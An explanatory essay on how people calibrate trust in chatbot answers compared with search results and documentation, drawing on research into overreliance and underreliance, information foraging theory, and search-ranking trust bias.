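# How users calibrate trust when chatbots replace documentation and search

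## What does it mean to trust a chatbot by the right amount?

A chatbot uses a large language model to answer questions in conversation. People now ask chatbots many questions they once took to a search engine or a manual, and Google shows its own generated summary, the AI Overview, on some search result pages. These AI answers are usually right but sometimes wrong, and readers often cannot tell which from the answer alone. Researchers who study trust calibration examine whether people accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones. This research predates chatbots and began with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers.

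Someone who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure may want to know whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. If they use the leaflet in the ibuprofen box, they have to find the section on other medicines. That section may name only a drug class, ACE inhibitors, so they also have to know that lisinopril belongs to it. A search engine returns links, perhaps to a national health service, a pharmacy chain and a forum. The reader sees who publishes each page before opening it and may notice that two pages disagree, but still has to choose, read and combine them.

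A chatbot returns a paragraph that names both drugs and gives a verdict. It has already matched lisinopril to its class, which helps someone who did not know the term, and the reader only has to read the answer. However, a wrong paragraph can be just as long and fluent as a right one. To find out which it is, the reader must open a cited page (if there is one), go back to the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. This takes time and effort, and nothing obliges the reader to do it.

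### Trust and reliance

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. For example, someone trusts a chatbot if they expect it to be right about ibuprofen, and relies on it if they take a tablet on its advice.

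People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Someone using AI answers overrelies, like the crew, when they accept a wrong answer, and underrelies, like the mill operators, when they reject a correct one.

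*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, counting overreliance only when a person first had the right answer and then gave it up for wrong advice. The aim is to separate people whom the advice misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. This makes sense for a physician who has already formed a diagnosis, but the broader definition is more useful for people who ask because they don't know, since they have no right answer to give up.

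Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two properties that are important for chatbots, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in reliability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A chatbot may be reliable when asked for a common drug's class but much less reliable when asked about an unusual combination of three drugs. One overall level of trust cannot fit both questions, so calibrated trust must match the chatbot's reliability on the question at hand.

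Surveys such as the Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey on AI summaries measure trust as an attitude, while logs and experiments measure behaviour. The two can differ. Lee and See note that people may trust a system and still not use it, because they lack the time or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a client does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

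*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, so they explained only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence reported lower trust. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low score can therefore accompany careful use, but the correlation between using the evidence and lower trust doesn't show which led to the other.

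Trust ratings predict reliance better when researchers collect them case by case. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave medical doctors a series of 30 cases and a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 doctors and trust levels were not randomly assigned. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from what people did during the task, but could not do so accurately.

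### Matching the average and spotting the errors

Suppose that a chatbot answers 90% of a person's questions correctly. (The figure is only for the arithmetic, since real error rates vary a great deal with the question.) The person accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Over 100 questions this gives:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 81 | 8 | 89 |
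| Person rejects | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and a person accepts 89 of the 100. Their trust looks almost perfectly calibrated, but they catch only two of the ten errors and reject nine right answers. Of the 89 answers they accept, 91% are right, so their judgement improves on the chatbot's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

How many questions the person gets right depends on what they do after rejecting a chatbot answer. If every question has a yes or no answer, and rejecting one means choosing the other, they end with 83 right answers (81 plus 2), compared with 90 if they had accepted everything. If they look up each rejected answer in a source that is never wrong, they end with 92, but nine of the eleven look-ups only confirm what the chatbot wrote.

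Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general case for yes-or-no decisions. They distinguish how often a person follows the AI (the quantity of reliance) from whether the person follows it in the right cases (the quality). In their example, an AI is right in seven decisions out of ten and a person follows it in seven. The final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which seven the person follows. More generally, if *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* is the share of its answers that the person accepts, final accuracy can fall anywhere from *p* + *A* − 1 to 1 − *p* + *A*, as long as *A* lies between 1 − *p* and *p*. For the person in the table, that range is 79% to 99%. Someone who accepted the same share of answers at random could expect an accuracy of *pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*), or 81.2%, which is only slightly below the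 person's 83%.

Accepting a chatbot's answers as often as they are correct is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. Schemmer and colleagues make the point by separating random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, a person does best to accept every answer from a source that is more accurate than they are, and none from one that is less accurate. Rejecting answers selectively helps only to the extent that the person can pick out the wrong ones.

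*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to split the loss in performance into two parts. It compares real people with two ideal decision-makers. The first has the same information as the people and uses it perfectly. The second does too, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the people did. The gap between the two ideals is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second ideal and the real people is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. We can roughly apply this to the person in the table if the questions are yes-or-no. Perfect selection would give 100 right answers, and perfect selection with exactly 89 acceptances would give 99, so the reliance loss is one point. The person got 83 right, so the discrimination loss is the remaining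 sixteen points.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. As the original study had reported, participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main analysis inflates this gap because its ideal decision-maker has something close to hindsight, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

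### How experiments measure reliance

Researchers can only measure reliance if they know which answers are wrong, so most experiments fix the answers in advance and plant errors among them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, read advice that the researchers had already generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the LSAT questions, where half of the advice was wrong, they got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% with the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was correct. Overreliance and underreliance together account for the 16-point gap.

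Researchers do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured the appropriateness of reliance objectively. Sixteen reported final accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure on which the person in the table would get a perfect score.

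*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible tests for excessive reliance. The first is whether people accept more answers than the system gets right, and the second is whether they accept wrong answers more readily than right ones. The person in the table passes both tests, accepting 89% of answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, and 90% of the right answers but still 80% of the wrong ones. The third test also requires knowing what people would have answered without help.

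Final accuracy has a different weakness, since it can rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

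Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that avoids both problems. Each uses only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

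They tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in about 30% of the cases where they should have, and held out against wrong advice in about 72%. So they mostly underrelied, although overreliance gets most of the attention. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the first measure and nine used the second.

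Two features of these designs limit what they show about chatbots. First, half of the advice in both the hotel and LSAT experiments contained planted errors, and participants who notice that many mistakes may become warier than users of a system that is right nine times in ten. Second, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which few people do before asking a chatbot. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may cling to their first answer. Bo and colleagues defend the step, arguing that paid participants who see the advice straight away have little reason to think for themselves, and so overrely more than people with a stake in the question would.

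Some studies also record whether people open a cited page, search again or consult the evidence. This behavior is closer to what a reader does about the ibuprofen answer, and researchers can record it outside the laboratory. But it measures effort, and researchers can't tell from a click whether the person read the page or would have caught a wrong answer by reading it.

### How far AI answers have replaced search

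So far, people mostly use chatbots in addition to search. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reported in September that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, according to the web analytics company Similarweb. Other research that Southern covers found fewer searches and fewer clicks, which is compatible with the 95% figure because people can still use Google but use it less.

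*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, gives the most detailed picture. It recorded the browsing of 308 American Chrome users from May 2025 onwards. Even among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. Sessions that combined the two included visits to 20.8 different sites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and just over six for a chatbot alone. When people in combined sessions switched tools and did not go back, 60% of the switches were from search to the chatbot.

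Gholami and colleagues also followed a larger panel from 2019 to 2024 and compared people's browsing before and after they started using a chatbot. The number of different sites people visited rose and stayed higher, and their searching rose briefly. In their draft, Gholami and colleagues conclude that chatbots can complement search. This conclusion needs some caution because people may start using a chatbot when they take on a larger task, which would itself increase their browsing. An earlier study they cite, which used data from the same panel company, found that searching declined after adoption.

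The 8% also leaves out a large part of the change, because Gholami and colleagues classified sessions by the sites people visited. Someone who reads an AI Overview on Google and visits no other site counts as having used only search.

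## How does foraging theory explain where people look and when they stop?

Someone who has just read an answer can stop there, open another site or search again. Information foraging theory explains this choice by what the person expects to learn from each option and how much time and effort it will take. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the theory in the 1990s at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where they studied how people find documents in large collections.

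Foraging theory takes its mathematics from biology. Animals spend time and energy finding food, and natural selection favours those that get more energy for what they spend. Biologists can therefore calculate how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on, and compare that with how long it actually stays. The web usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Information Foraging Theory*, describes a 1977 experiment in which great tits had to open sealed cups to reach mealworms. Making the lids harder to open simulated a longer flight between cups, and the birds then stayed longer at each one.

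Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied foraging theory to information search by replacing energy with valuable information. On their account, people adapt how they search to gain as much valuable information as they can for their time and effort. A document's value depends on the task. A page about ACE inhibitors is very useful to someone who takes lisinopril and has a headache, but of little use to someone choosing a pension.

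*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) sets out the full theory, which has three models. The patch model describes how long people stay with a source, the diet model describes which kinds of source they choose, and the scent model describes how they guess what a source contains before opening it. Pirolli's 2007 book applied these ideas to the web. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, explains the mathematics of both works.

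### When to leave a page

A patch is a place where information is gathered together, such as a web page, a manual or a list of search results. People divide their time between getting to patches and using them. If *G* is the total value of the information they gain, *B* the time they spend between patches and *W* the time they spend within them, their rate of gain is

*R* = *G* / (*B* + *W*)

On the web, *B* includes typing a query, scanning the results and waiting for a page to load, while *W* is mostly reading. The equation leaves out physical energy because searching takes so little of it. Mental effort tends to rise with time, so the time terms also account for it.

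A person who wants the highest rate of gain has to decide when to leave each patch. If every minute of reading were equally useful, they would have no reason to leave before the end. Scatter/Gather, an experimental document browser that Pirolli and Card analysed in 1995, came close to this. It listed the titles in each cluster of documents in no particular order, so relevant titles turned up at a steady rate. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the browser put the most relevant titles first, users would gain less and less as they read down the list and would do better to leave before the end.

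Most sources have diminishing returns of this kind. Search engines put the most promising results at the top, and later pages often repeat information from earlier ones. According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, the best time for a forager to leave such a patch is when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate over the whole environment, including travel time.

For example, suppose that all pages are alike and that after *t* minutes on a page, a reader has gained 1 − e^(−*t*/2) of its value. This comes to 39% after one minute, 63% after two and 78% after three. At any moment the reader is gaining ½e^(−*t*/2) per minute. If the next page takes *d* minutes to reach, the average rate is (1 − e^(−*t*/2)) / (*t* + *d*). The best time to leave is when the two rates are equal, which happens when

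e^(*t*/2) = 1 + (*t* + *d*)/2

The optimal stay is about 1.7 minutes if the next page is 1 minute away, and about 0.6 minutes if it is 0.1 minutes (six seconds) away. The table gives the rate of gain for these two stays and for a longer one, counting the full value of a page as 1.

| Time on each page | Share of the page's value gained | Gain per minute, next page 1 minute away | Gain per minute, next page 0.1 minutes away |
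|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 minutes | 26% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1.7 minutes | 57% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 3 minutes | 78% | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Faster access therefore shortens reading even when the pages have not changed. When the next page is six seconds away, the reader takes only 26% of each page's value instead of 57%, but gets through about 86 pages an hour instead of 22 and gains more overall. Short visits don't show that people have become careless or that pages have become worse. However, the calculation assumes that the part people skip is the least valuable. If the last paragraph of a page on ibuprofen warns people with kidney disease not to take it, leaving early could be a serious mistake for some readers.

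Better pages shorten visits too. If readers gained value twice as fast and the next page still took a minute to reach, the best visit length would fall from 1.7 minutes to about 1.1, but readers would leave with 68% of the page's value, more than before. Shorter visits alone therefore don't show whether readers are getting more or less from each page.

Nielsen used the theorem in 2003 to argue that Google made people leave websites sooner. People put up with poor sites when good ones were hard to find, but they had less reason to stay on any page once a good site was only a query and a click away. His argument rests on the theorem rather than on a comparison of visit lengths before and after Google.

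### Which sources to ignore

The patch model assumes that a source is worth opening. The diet model covers when people should skip a source that contains something useful. The best strategy is to rank kinds of item by profitability, which is an item's value divided by the time it takes to process, and work down the list. People should stop when the next kind is less profitable than the rate already available from the better ones, because their time would be better spent on those.

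Bryant takes an example from Pirolli's book. A woman runs a business by email and makes $10 on every order. She also gets spam, and one spam message in a hundred saves her $10, so each is worth 10 cents on average. Any message takes a minute to read, so the profitability of spam is 10 cents a minute. If orders arrive at a rate of λ per minute, the rate of gain from reading only orders is 10λ / (1 + λ) dollars a minute. With one order every four hours, this is about 4 cents a minute, and she should read the spam as well. With one order an hour, it is about 16 cents, and she should ignore the spam. The two rates are equal at about one order every 99 minutes.

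The amount of spam doesn't affect this calculation. Once orders are frequent enough, she should ignore every spam message, whether she gets five a day or five hundred. Similarly, someone who can quickly find a good page from a national health service has no reason to read forum posts about ibuprofen, however many there are. If the good page is hard to find, the forum becomes worth reading.

The woman judges each message by the average value of its kind, because she can't know its actual value until she reads it. This saves time, but she misses the one spam message in a hundred that was worth opening.

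### Guessing what a link leads to

People usually know more about a source than what kind it is. They use cues, such as a link's title or the snippet beneath it, to guess what they will find and how much time and effort it will take. These cues are called information scent. For someone with the ibuprofen question, a link labelled "Taking ibuprofen with other medicines" has a strong scent, while one labelled "Our products" has almost none.

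Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer model of a web user that calculates scent from words. It compares each word in a link with each word in the user's goal. The strength of a pair depends on how often the two words occur together in a large body of text, relative to how common each one is. The scent of the link is the sum over all pairs:

scent = Σᵢ Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ

Here *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between link word *j* and goal word *i*, and *W*ⱼ is the attention the user gives to link word *j*. Attention to each word falls as links get longer, so beyond about 20 words, extra text adds almost nothing. A link can have a strong scent without repeating any word of the goal. In Fu and Pirolli's example, someone looking for "medical treatments for cancer" sees a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam".

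The model sometimes chooses a link with a weaker scent, because real people vary. In its first version, the probability of choosing link *n* is e^(scent of *n*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression for every link on the page, where τ sets how random the choice is. A link's chances therefore depend on the other links on the page. If τ is 1 and a page has two links, with scents of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first about 73% of the time. Adding another link with a scent of 2 lowers the first link's probability to 42%.

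Scent can also mislead. Bryant reproduces a calculation by Pirolli of how many pages people have to view when cues sometimes point the wrong way. As long as the error rate is 10% or lower, search stays efficient even for pages many links away. Above that, the number of pages viewed rises steeply with distance. A simple example shows why such a threshold can exist. If every page has ten wrong links and a reader follows each of them 5% of the time, a wrong turn leads on average to half a further wrong page, then a quarter and so on, which adds up to one extra page. At 20%, it leads to two further pages, then four, then eight.

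### Tests on web users

In their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card calculated the best way to use Scatter/Gather but did little to test whether people used it that way. The four participants, including Pirolli and Card themselves, mainly supplied timings for the calculations. In two studies, Fu and Pirolli compared their model with what web users did.

In the first study, four people each did two tasks on the open web. They had to find a shop selling a set of posters for the film *Antz*, and the date and a photograph for a comedy troupe's visit. The researchers recorded their keystrokes, eye movements and spoken thoughts. The model ranked all the links on each page by scent. Of the 91 links participants clicked, 19 were ranked first and 15 were ranked second. Only two were the first link on the page, and three were the second.

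The evidence on when people leave a site was much weaker. The average scent of the links fell just before they left, as the theory predicts, but the drop could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.56). Participants' comments, such as "it seems that I don't have much luck with this site", fit the theory better. Bryant's review calls the expected value of further links a strong predictor of leaving, which is more than this result supports.

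For the second study, Fu and Pirolli used 590 browsing sessions from 74 people who had looked for information either in Yahoo's help pages or on PARC's internal website. One task was to find out how to stop spam in a Yahoo email account. This time the model considered links from the top of the page down and could settle for a good one without looking at the rest. The researchers compared it with the earlier version, which considered every link, and with a version that stopped based only on the number of links already read. The table gives the share of the variation in people's link choices that each version accounted for (*R*²).

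| Version of the model | Yahoo help pages | PARC website |
|---|---|---|
| Considers links in order and settles for a good one | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Considers every link | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Stops according to position alone | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The best version of the model also predicted how often people would go back from each page, with an *R*² of 0.80 for Yahoo and 0.73 for PARC. Its rule for going back resembles Charnov's theorem, since the model becomes more likely to go back as the average scent on a page drops below that of earlier pages. This is better evidence about leaving than the first study's, though it concerns going back a page rather than abandoning a site.

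These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers asked participants not to use the sites' search boxes, discarded sessions in which they did, and left out the 30% of pages with the fewest visits. Whenever the model chose a different link from the participant, they put it back on the participant's path. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that scent predicts the next click from a given page than that it predicts a whole search. When the model ran without these corrections, it usually found the target less often than people did. On one PARC task, for example, it succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 87% of participants' sessions.

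### Good enough

People in the second study accepted the first link that was good enough rather than looking for the best one on the page, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The links that people often chose but the exhaustive version missed were mostly ones they came to early, while those that it chose and people ignored were mostly near the bottom.

Satisficing is consistent with the theory as Pirolli and Card presented it. They used the best possible strategy to describe what an environment rewards and did not claim that people calculate it. Looking at every link takes time, so stopping early can be a sensible way to raise the rate of gain, but it can also make people miss what they came for. On four of the eight PARC tasks, neither the participants nor the satisficing version of the model found the right page. The version that evaluated every link found it in 7% to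 24% of runs.

People also use simple rules to decide when to stop. Bryant describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants divided their time between two tasks. Their behaviour best fitted a rule that starts with a fixed amount of time and adds a little after each success. People can follow such a rule without knowing the average rate of gain elsewhere. Duggan and Payne also found that people who skim a text read each section until they gain too little from it, then skip to the next. Skimming works if the start of each section is a good guide to the rest, but not if the useful points are scattered at random.

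The marginal value theorem assumes that people know what they would gain by leaving. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024), which begins to adapt the theory to chatbots, distinguishes the value and cost people expect from those they actually encounter. In the worked example, a reader who believes the next page is a minute away when it is only six seconds away stays for 1.7 minutes and gains 0.32 per minute instead of 0.37. Someone who overestimates how long it takes to open a source may also stay too long, without ever learning that the estimate was wrong.

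### When people do not follow scent

The theory has more trouble explaining the behaviour of people who use screen readers, the software that reads web pages aloud to blind and partially sighted people. *Challenging information foraging theory* (Vigo and Harper, 2013) examined what these users do when they get into difficulty on the web. Some deliberately clicked links with a weak scent. Others left useless or inaccessible content, or went back to a place they knew, called a "shelter" in the paper. Vigo and Harper conclude that in these situations users are guided by the need to get away from the page and regain some autonomy, rather than by scent or usefulness. Models based on sighted users would treat this behaviour as noise.

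A defender of the theory could reply that an inaccessible page is so hard to use that leaving by any link is worthwhile. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice looks efficient if researchers can decide afterwards how hard each option was. Biologists partly solve the same problem by counting calories, which they can measure independently of what an animal chooses, because they cannot easily observe how much each meal contributes to its reproduction. Bryant points out that information has no equally good measure. Researchers usually use relevance, but it depends on what the person already knows and can change during a search.

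Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that foraging theory describes people who gather information that already exists, so it no longer fully describes people who prompt a chatbot and refine what it produces.

### Relevant but false

The classic models include relevance and time but largely leave out the chance that information is false. The 1995 analysis measured value as the number of relevant documents a person collected. Experts had judged relevance in advance, and a document containing an error could count as much as any other. The scent calculation has the same gap. The links "ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril" and "ibuprofen is unsafe with lisinopril" share nearly all their words, so both can have a strong scent for someone wondering whether the drugs are safe together.

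The broader theory can account for whether information is true, because Pirolli defines the value of information by how much it improves the result of a task. Bryant repeats Pirolli's example of a shopper who visits a price comparison site. If the product costs $*X* at one shop and the site leads to an equivalent for $*Y*, the visit is worth *X* − *Y* − *C*, where *C* is the cost of the visit. If the lower price is wrong, the shopper saves nothing and loses *C*. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats *Y* as known.

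The patch and diet models have no separate term for whether information is true, although Pirolli recognised that web users are uncertain about this and Bryant lists "veracity" among the things they cannot be sure of. Bryant wrote his review for military intelligence analysts, who cannot ignore the problem because opponents may deceive them. He therefore turned to a NATO standard that rates the reliability of a source and the truth of its content on separate six-point scales. Nielsen describes a later extension, published by Drias and Pasi in 2020, that scores social media material for credibility as well as relevance.

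Foraging theory leaves out whether information is true, which also affects its prediction about when people stop. In the patch model, a second page that repeats the first adds little new information, which is one reason to leave. But agreement from an independent source may be exactly what someone needs to judge whether the first page was right.

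## What changes when a written answer replaces a page of links?

When people read a chatbot's answer, they no longer choose which sources to open from a page of search results. How much this matters depends on how carefully they made that choice. Eye-tracking experiments suggest that people did judge the results, but relied on the search engine for much of the selection.

### Relying on the ranking

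Joachims, Granka and colleagues (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google for ten tasks, such as finding out where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more often. Either the top result was usually better, or the students favoured it because Google had put it first.

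To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second study, altering Google's pages before students saw them. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Judges who had not taken part then assessed how promising each result looked. The table covers the normal and swapped groups and counts cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

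| Result the judges preferred | Normal order: clicked first | Normal order: clicked second | Swapped: clicked first | Swapped: clicked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Neither | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |

Across the two groups, students picked the better result in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. When the judges saw no difference between the results, students chose the first one 20 times out of 24. Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the first result "trust bias". These proportions are rough because the counts are small and each student made several of the choices.

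Trust may not be the whole explanation. In the first study, the eye tracker showed people looking at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. People with no opinion of Google would behave similarly if they read down the page and took the first link that seemed good enough, as in Fu and Pirolli's model. It was also reasonable for students who could not tell the two results apart to take the first, since the judges preferred it in 36 cases and the second in 20 when the results were in their normal order.

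Students in the reversed group noticed that something was wrong with the results, though they did not suspect the researchers. They looked at more results, and the average position of the links they clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0, but they still chose less relevant results than the other groups did. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, likewise found that students examined poor rankings more closely but were still less successful. The 2005 paper's five authors all worked on this one too, and it used the same three orders, so it is not independent confirmation.

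When Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the right result down the page in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website.

Searchers appeared more discerning in a later experiment. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the study with 25 students in Germany. The result Google ranked first received about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was shown second and 50% when it was shown last. Students spent 17 seconds on the results page in the normal order and 38 seconds when the order was reversed. Position influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

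Better search skills might explain the difference, since most of these students studied library and information management or a related subject. The method may also have contributed, because students rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, when they already knew which pages had been useful. This could make their clicks look better informed than they were.

### Relying on search to remember

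People may also rely on computers to keep information for them. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them afterward than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

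These findings have had a mixed record. In 2018, a large replication project led by Colin Camerer failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper, one that had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. But Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well, as long as they think the saving is reliable.

Searching can also affect how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some participants to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works. These participants then rated their ability to answer unrelated questions more highly than people who had not searched did. The effect appeared even when the search engine returned no results, so what people learned cannot fully explain it. People who overestimate their own knowledge may also overestimate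 their ability to spot a wrong answer, although these experiments did not test that.

### From choosing a link to asking a question

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour imagine two people who want to learn about mutual funds. Webby types "mutual funds" into a search engine, compares titles, snippets and the reputations of the sites, and opens the link that looks most useful or easiest to read. Chad asks ChatGPT what mutual funds are, then asks follow-up questions. Both want to learn as much as they can for their effort, but Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour propose five ways Chad's situation differs from Webby's. They call these hypotheses "preliminary and un-verified" and base them on a thought experiment, earlier research and early observations from their own laboratory study.

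Telling a chatbot what one wants may take more effort than telling a search engine. A search engine accepts a word or two, whereas a chatbot works best with a clear question. The little evidence available is mixed. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (Capra and Arguello, 2023) describes a study in which ten students used a search engine and a chatbot side by side, and one student said it was easier to type a specific question into the chatbot. *Conversations over Clicks* (Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil, 2025) documents one researcher's attempts to learn a new topic from a chatbot, using questions that averaged 32 words. A long question may still save time if it replaces several searches.

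The effort of asking could also affect how thoroughly people read. Typing a 32-word question at 40 words a minute takes 48 seconds. In the earlier example of when to leave a page, a reader who needs 48 seconds to reach the next source should spend about 1.6 minutes on the current one. If tapping a suggested question brings a new answer within six seconds, the best reading time falls to 0.6 minutes. If answers resemble the pages in that example, making follow-up questions easier would lead people to read less of each answer.

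Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour also suggest that users treat a chat as a single patch that grows with every exchange, rather than as a collection of patches like the web. It is hard to say where one answer ends and a follow-up begins, and users have few ways to filter out what they do not need. Whether people see a chat as one patch is an open question. It matters for the theory because a reader who has got what they can from a web page has to go elsewhere to learn more, while a chatbot user can learn more by asking another question in the same chat.

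This makes it easy to keep relying on a source that is wrong. Chad often rephrases his question when he doesn't like the answer, but this does not give him an independent source. One of Capra and Arguello's students noticed that rewording a search produced many different answers, while rewording a question to the chatbot produced "around the same answer".

Web pages usually stay where people found them, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The same prompt may not bring back the same text, and the user may have to scroll through old chats to find it. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour therefore expect chatbots to take more effort than the web when the information someone needs is scattered over several answers. If people remember where to find information better than they remember the information itself, as Sparrow and colleagues found, the lack of a fixed location could be a real loss.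 Remembering that a chatbot once answered a question about ibuprofen is much less help in finding the information again than remembering that a health service's website has a page on it.

### Alternatives that stay out of sight

A results page also shows people the sources they don't open. Webby can see that there are videos, official guides and forum posts about mutual funds, even if she opens only one page. Chad sees one answer and doesn't know what else he could have read. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour expect him to miss better sources and see a narrower range of views as a result. One of Capra and Arguello's students also worried that with the chatbot you can't know "what maybe you're missing out on".

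Foraging theory makes this hypothesis plausible. The marginal value theorem assumes that people know what they could gain elsewhere, and search results give them a rough idea. Without those results, a person may stay with a mediocre answer because it seems adequate, or leave a good one because they wrongly believe the web has something better. The theorem does not predict which mistake is more common.

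A page of links can also help users recover from a bad ranking. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the results in their ranking experiments, students read further down the list and partly made up for the worse order. They could do this because the better results were still on the page. When a chatbot relies on a poor source or makes something up, the user may have nothing better on the screen to compare it with.

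However, many people use search engines and chatbots together. In Capra and Arguello's study, some students first asked the chatbot for an overview and a list of terms, then searched the web for each term. One asked it for the best measures for comparing shares, then looked up each measure separately. Alternatives were hidden only while the students stayed in the chat. The chatbot still has a good deal of influence when people work this way, because they may never search for a measure it omits.

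### Trust in place of scent

On the web, the cues around a link, known as information scent, let people judge a page before spending time on it. Chatbot users have no answer to judge until the chatbot has written it. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that people rely on trust instead. In their account, a user starts with an expectation of how useful and accurate the answer will be, based on the chatbot's reputation, what they have heard and their own experience. After reading the answer, they may look for citations, ask for reasons or check a fact elsewhere. What they find changes their expectations for next time.

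In this account, people put more effort into judging accuracy when a mistake would have worse consequences, and trust moderates this relationship by changing how strongly the stakes affect their effort. For example, someone with little trust in a chatbot might check a drug dose much more carefully than the release date of a film, while someone with a lot of trust might check neither. Overtrust and undertrust are then misjudgements of an answer's value and the harm it could do.

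If trust does replace scent, people's judgements before asking will often be less precise. Scent varies from link to link, but a person may trust a chatbot about equally before every question, unless they have learned which questions it handles badly. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has poor specificity.

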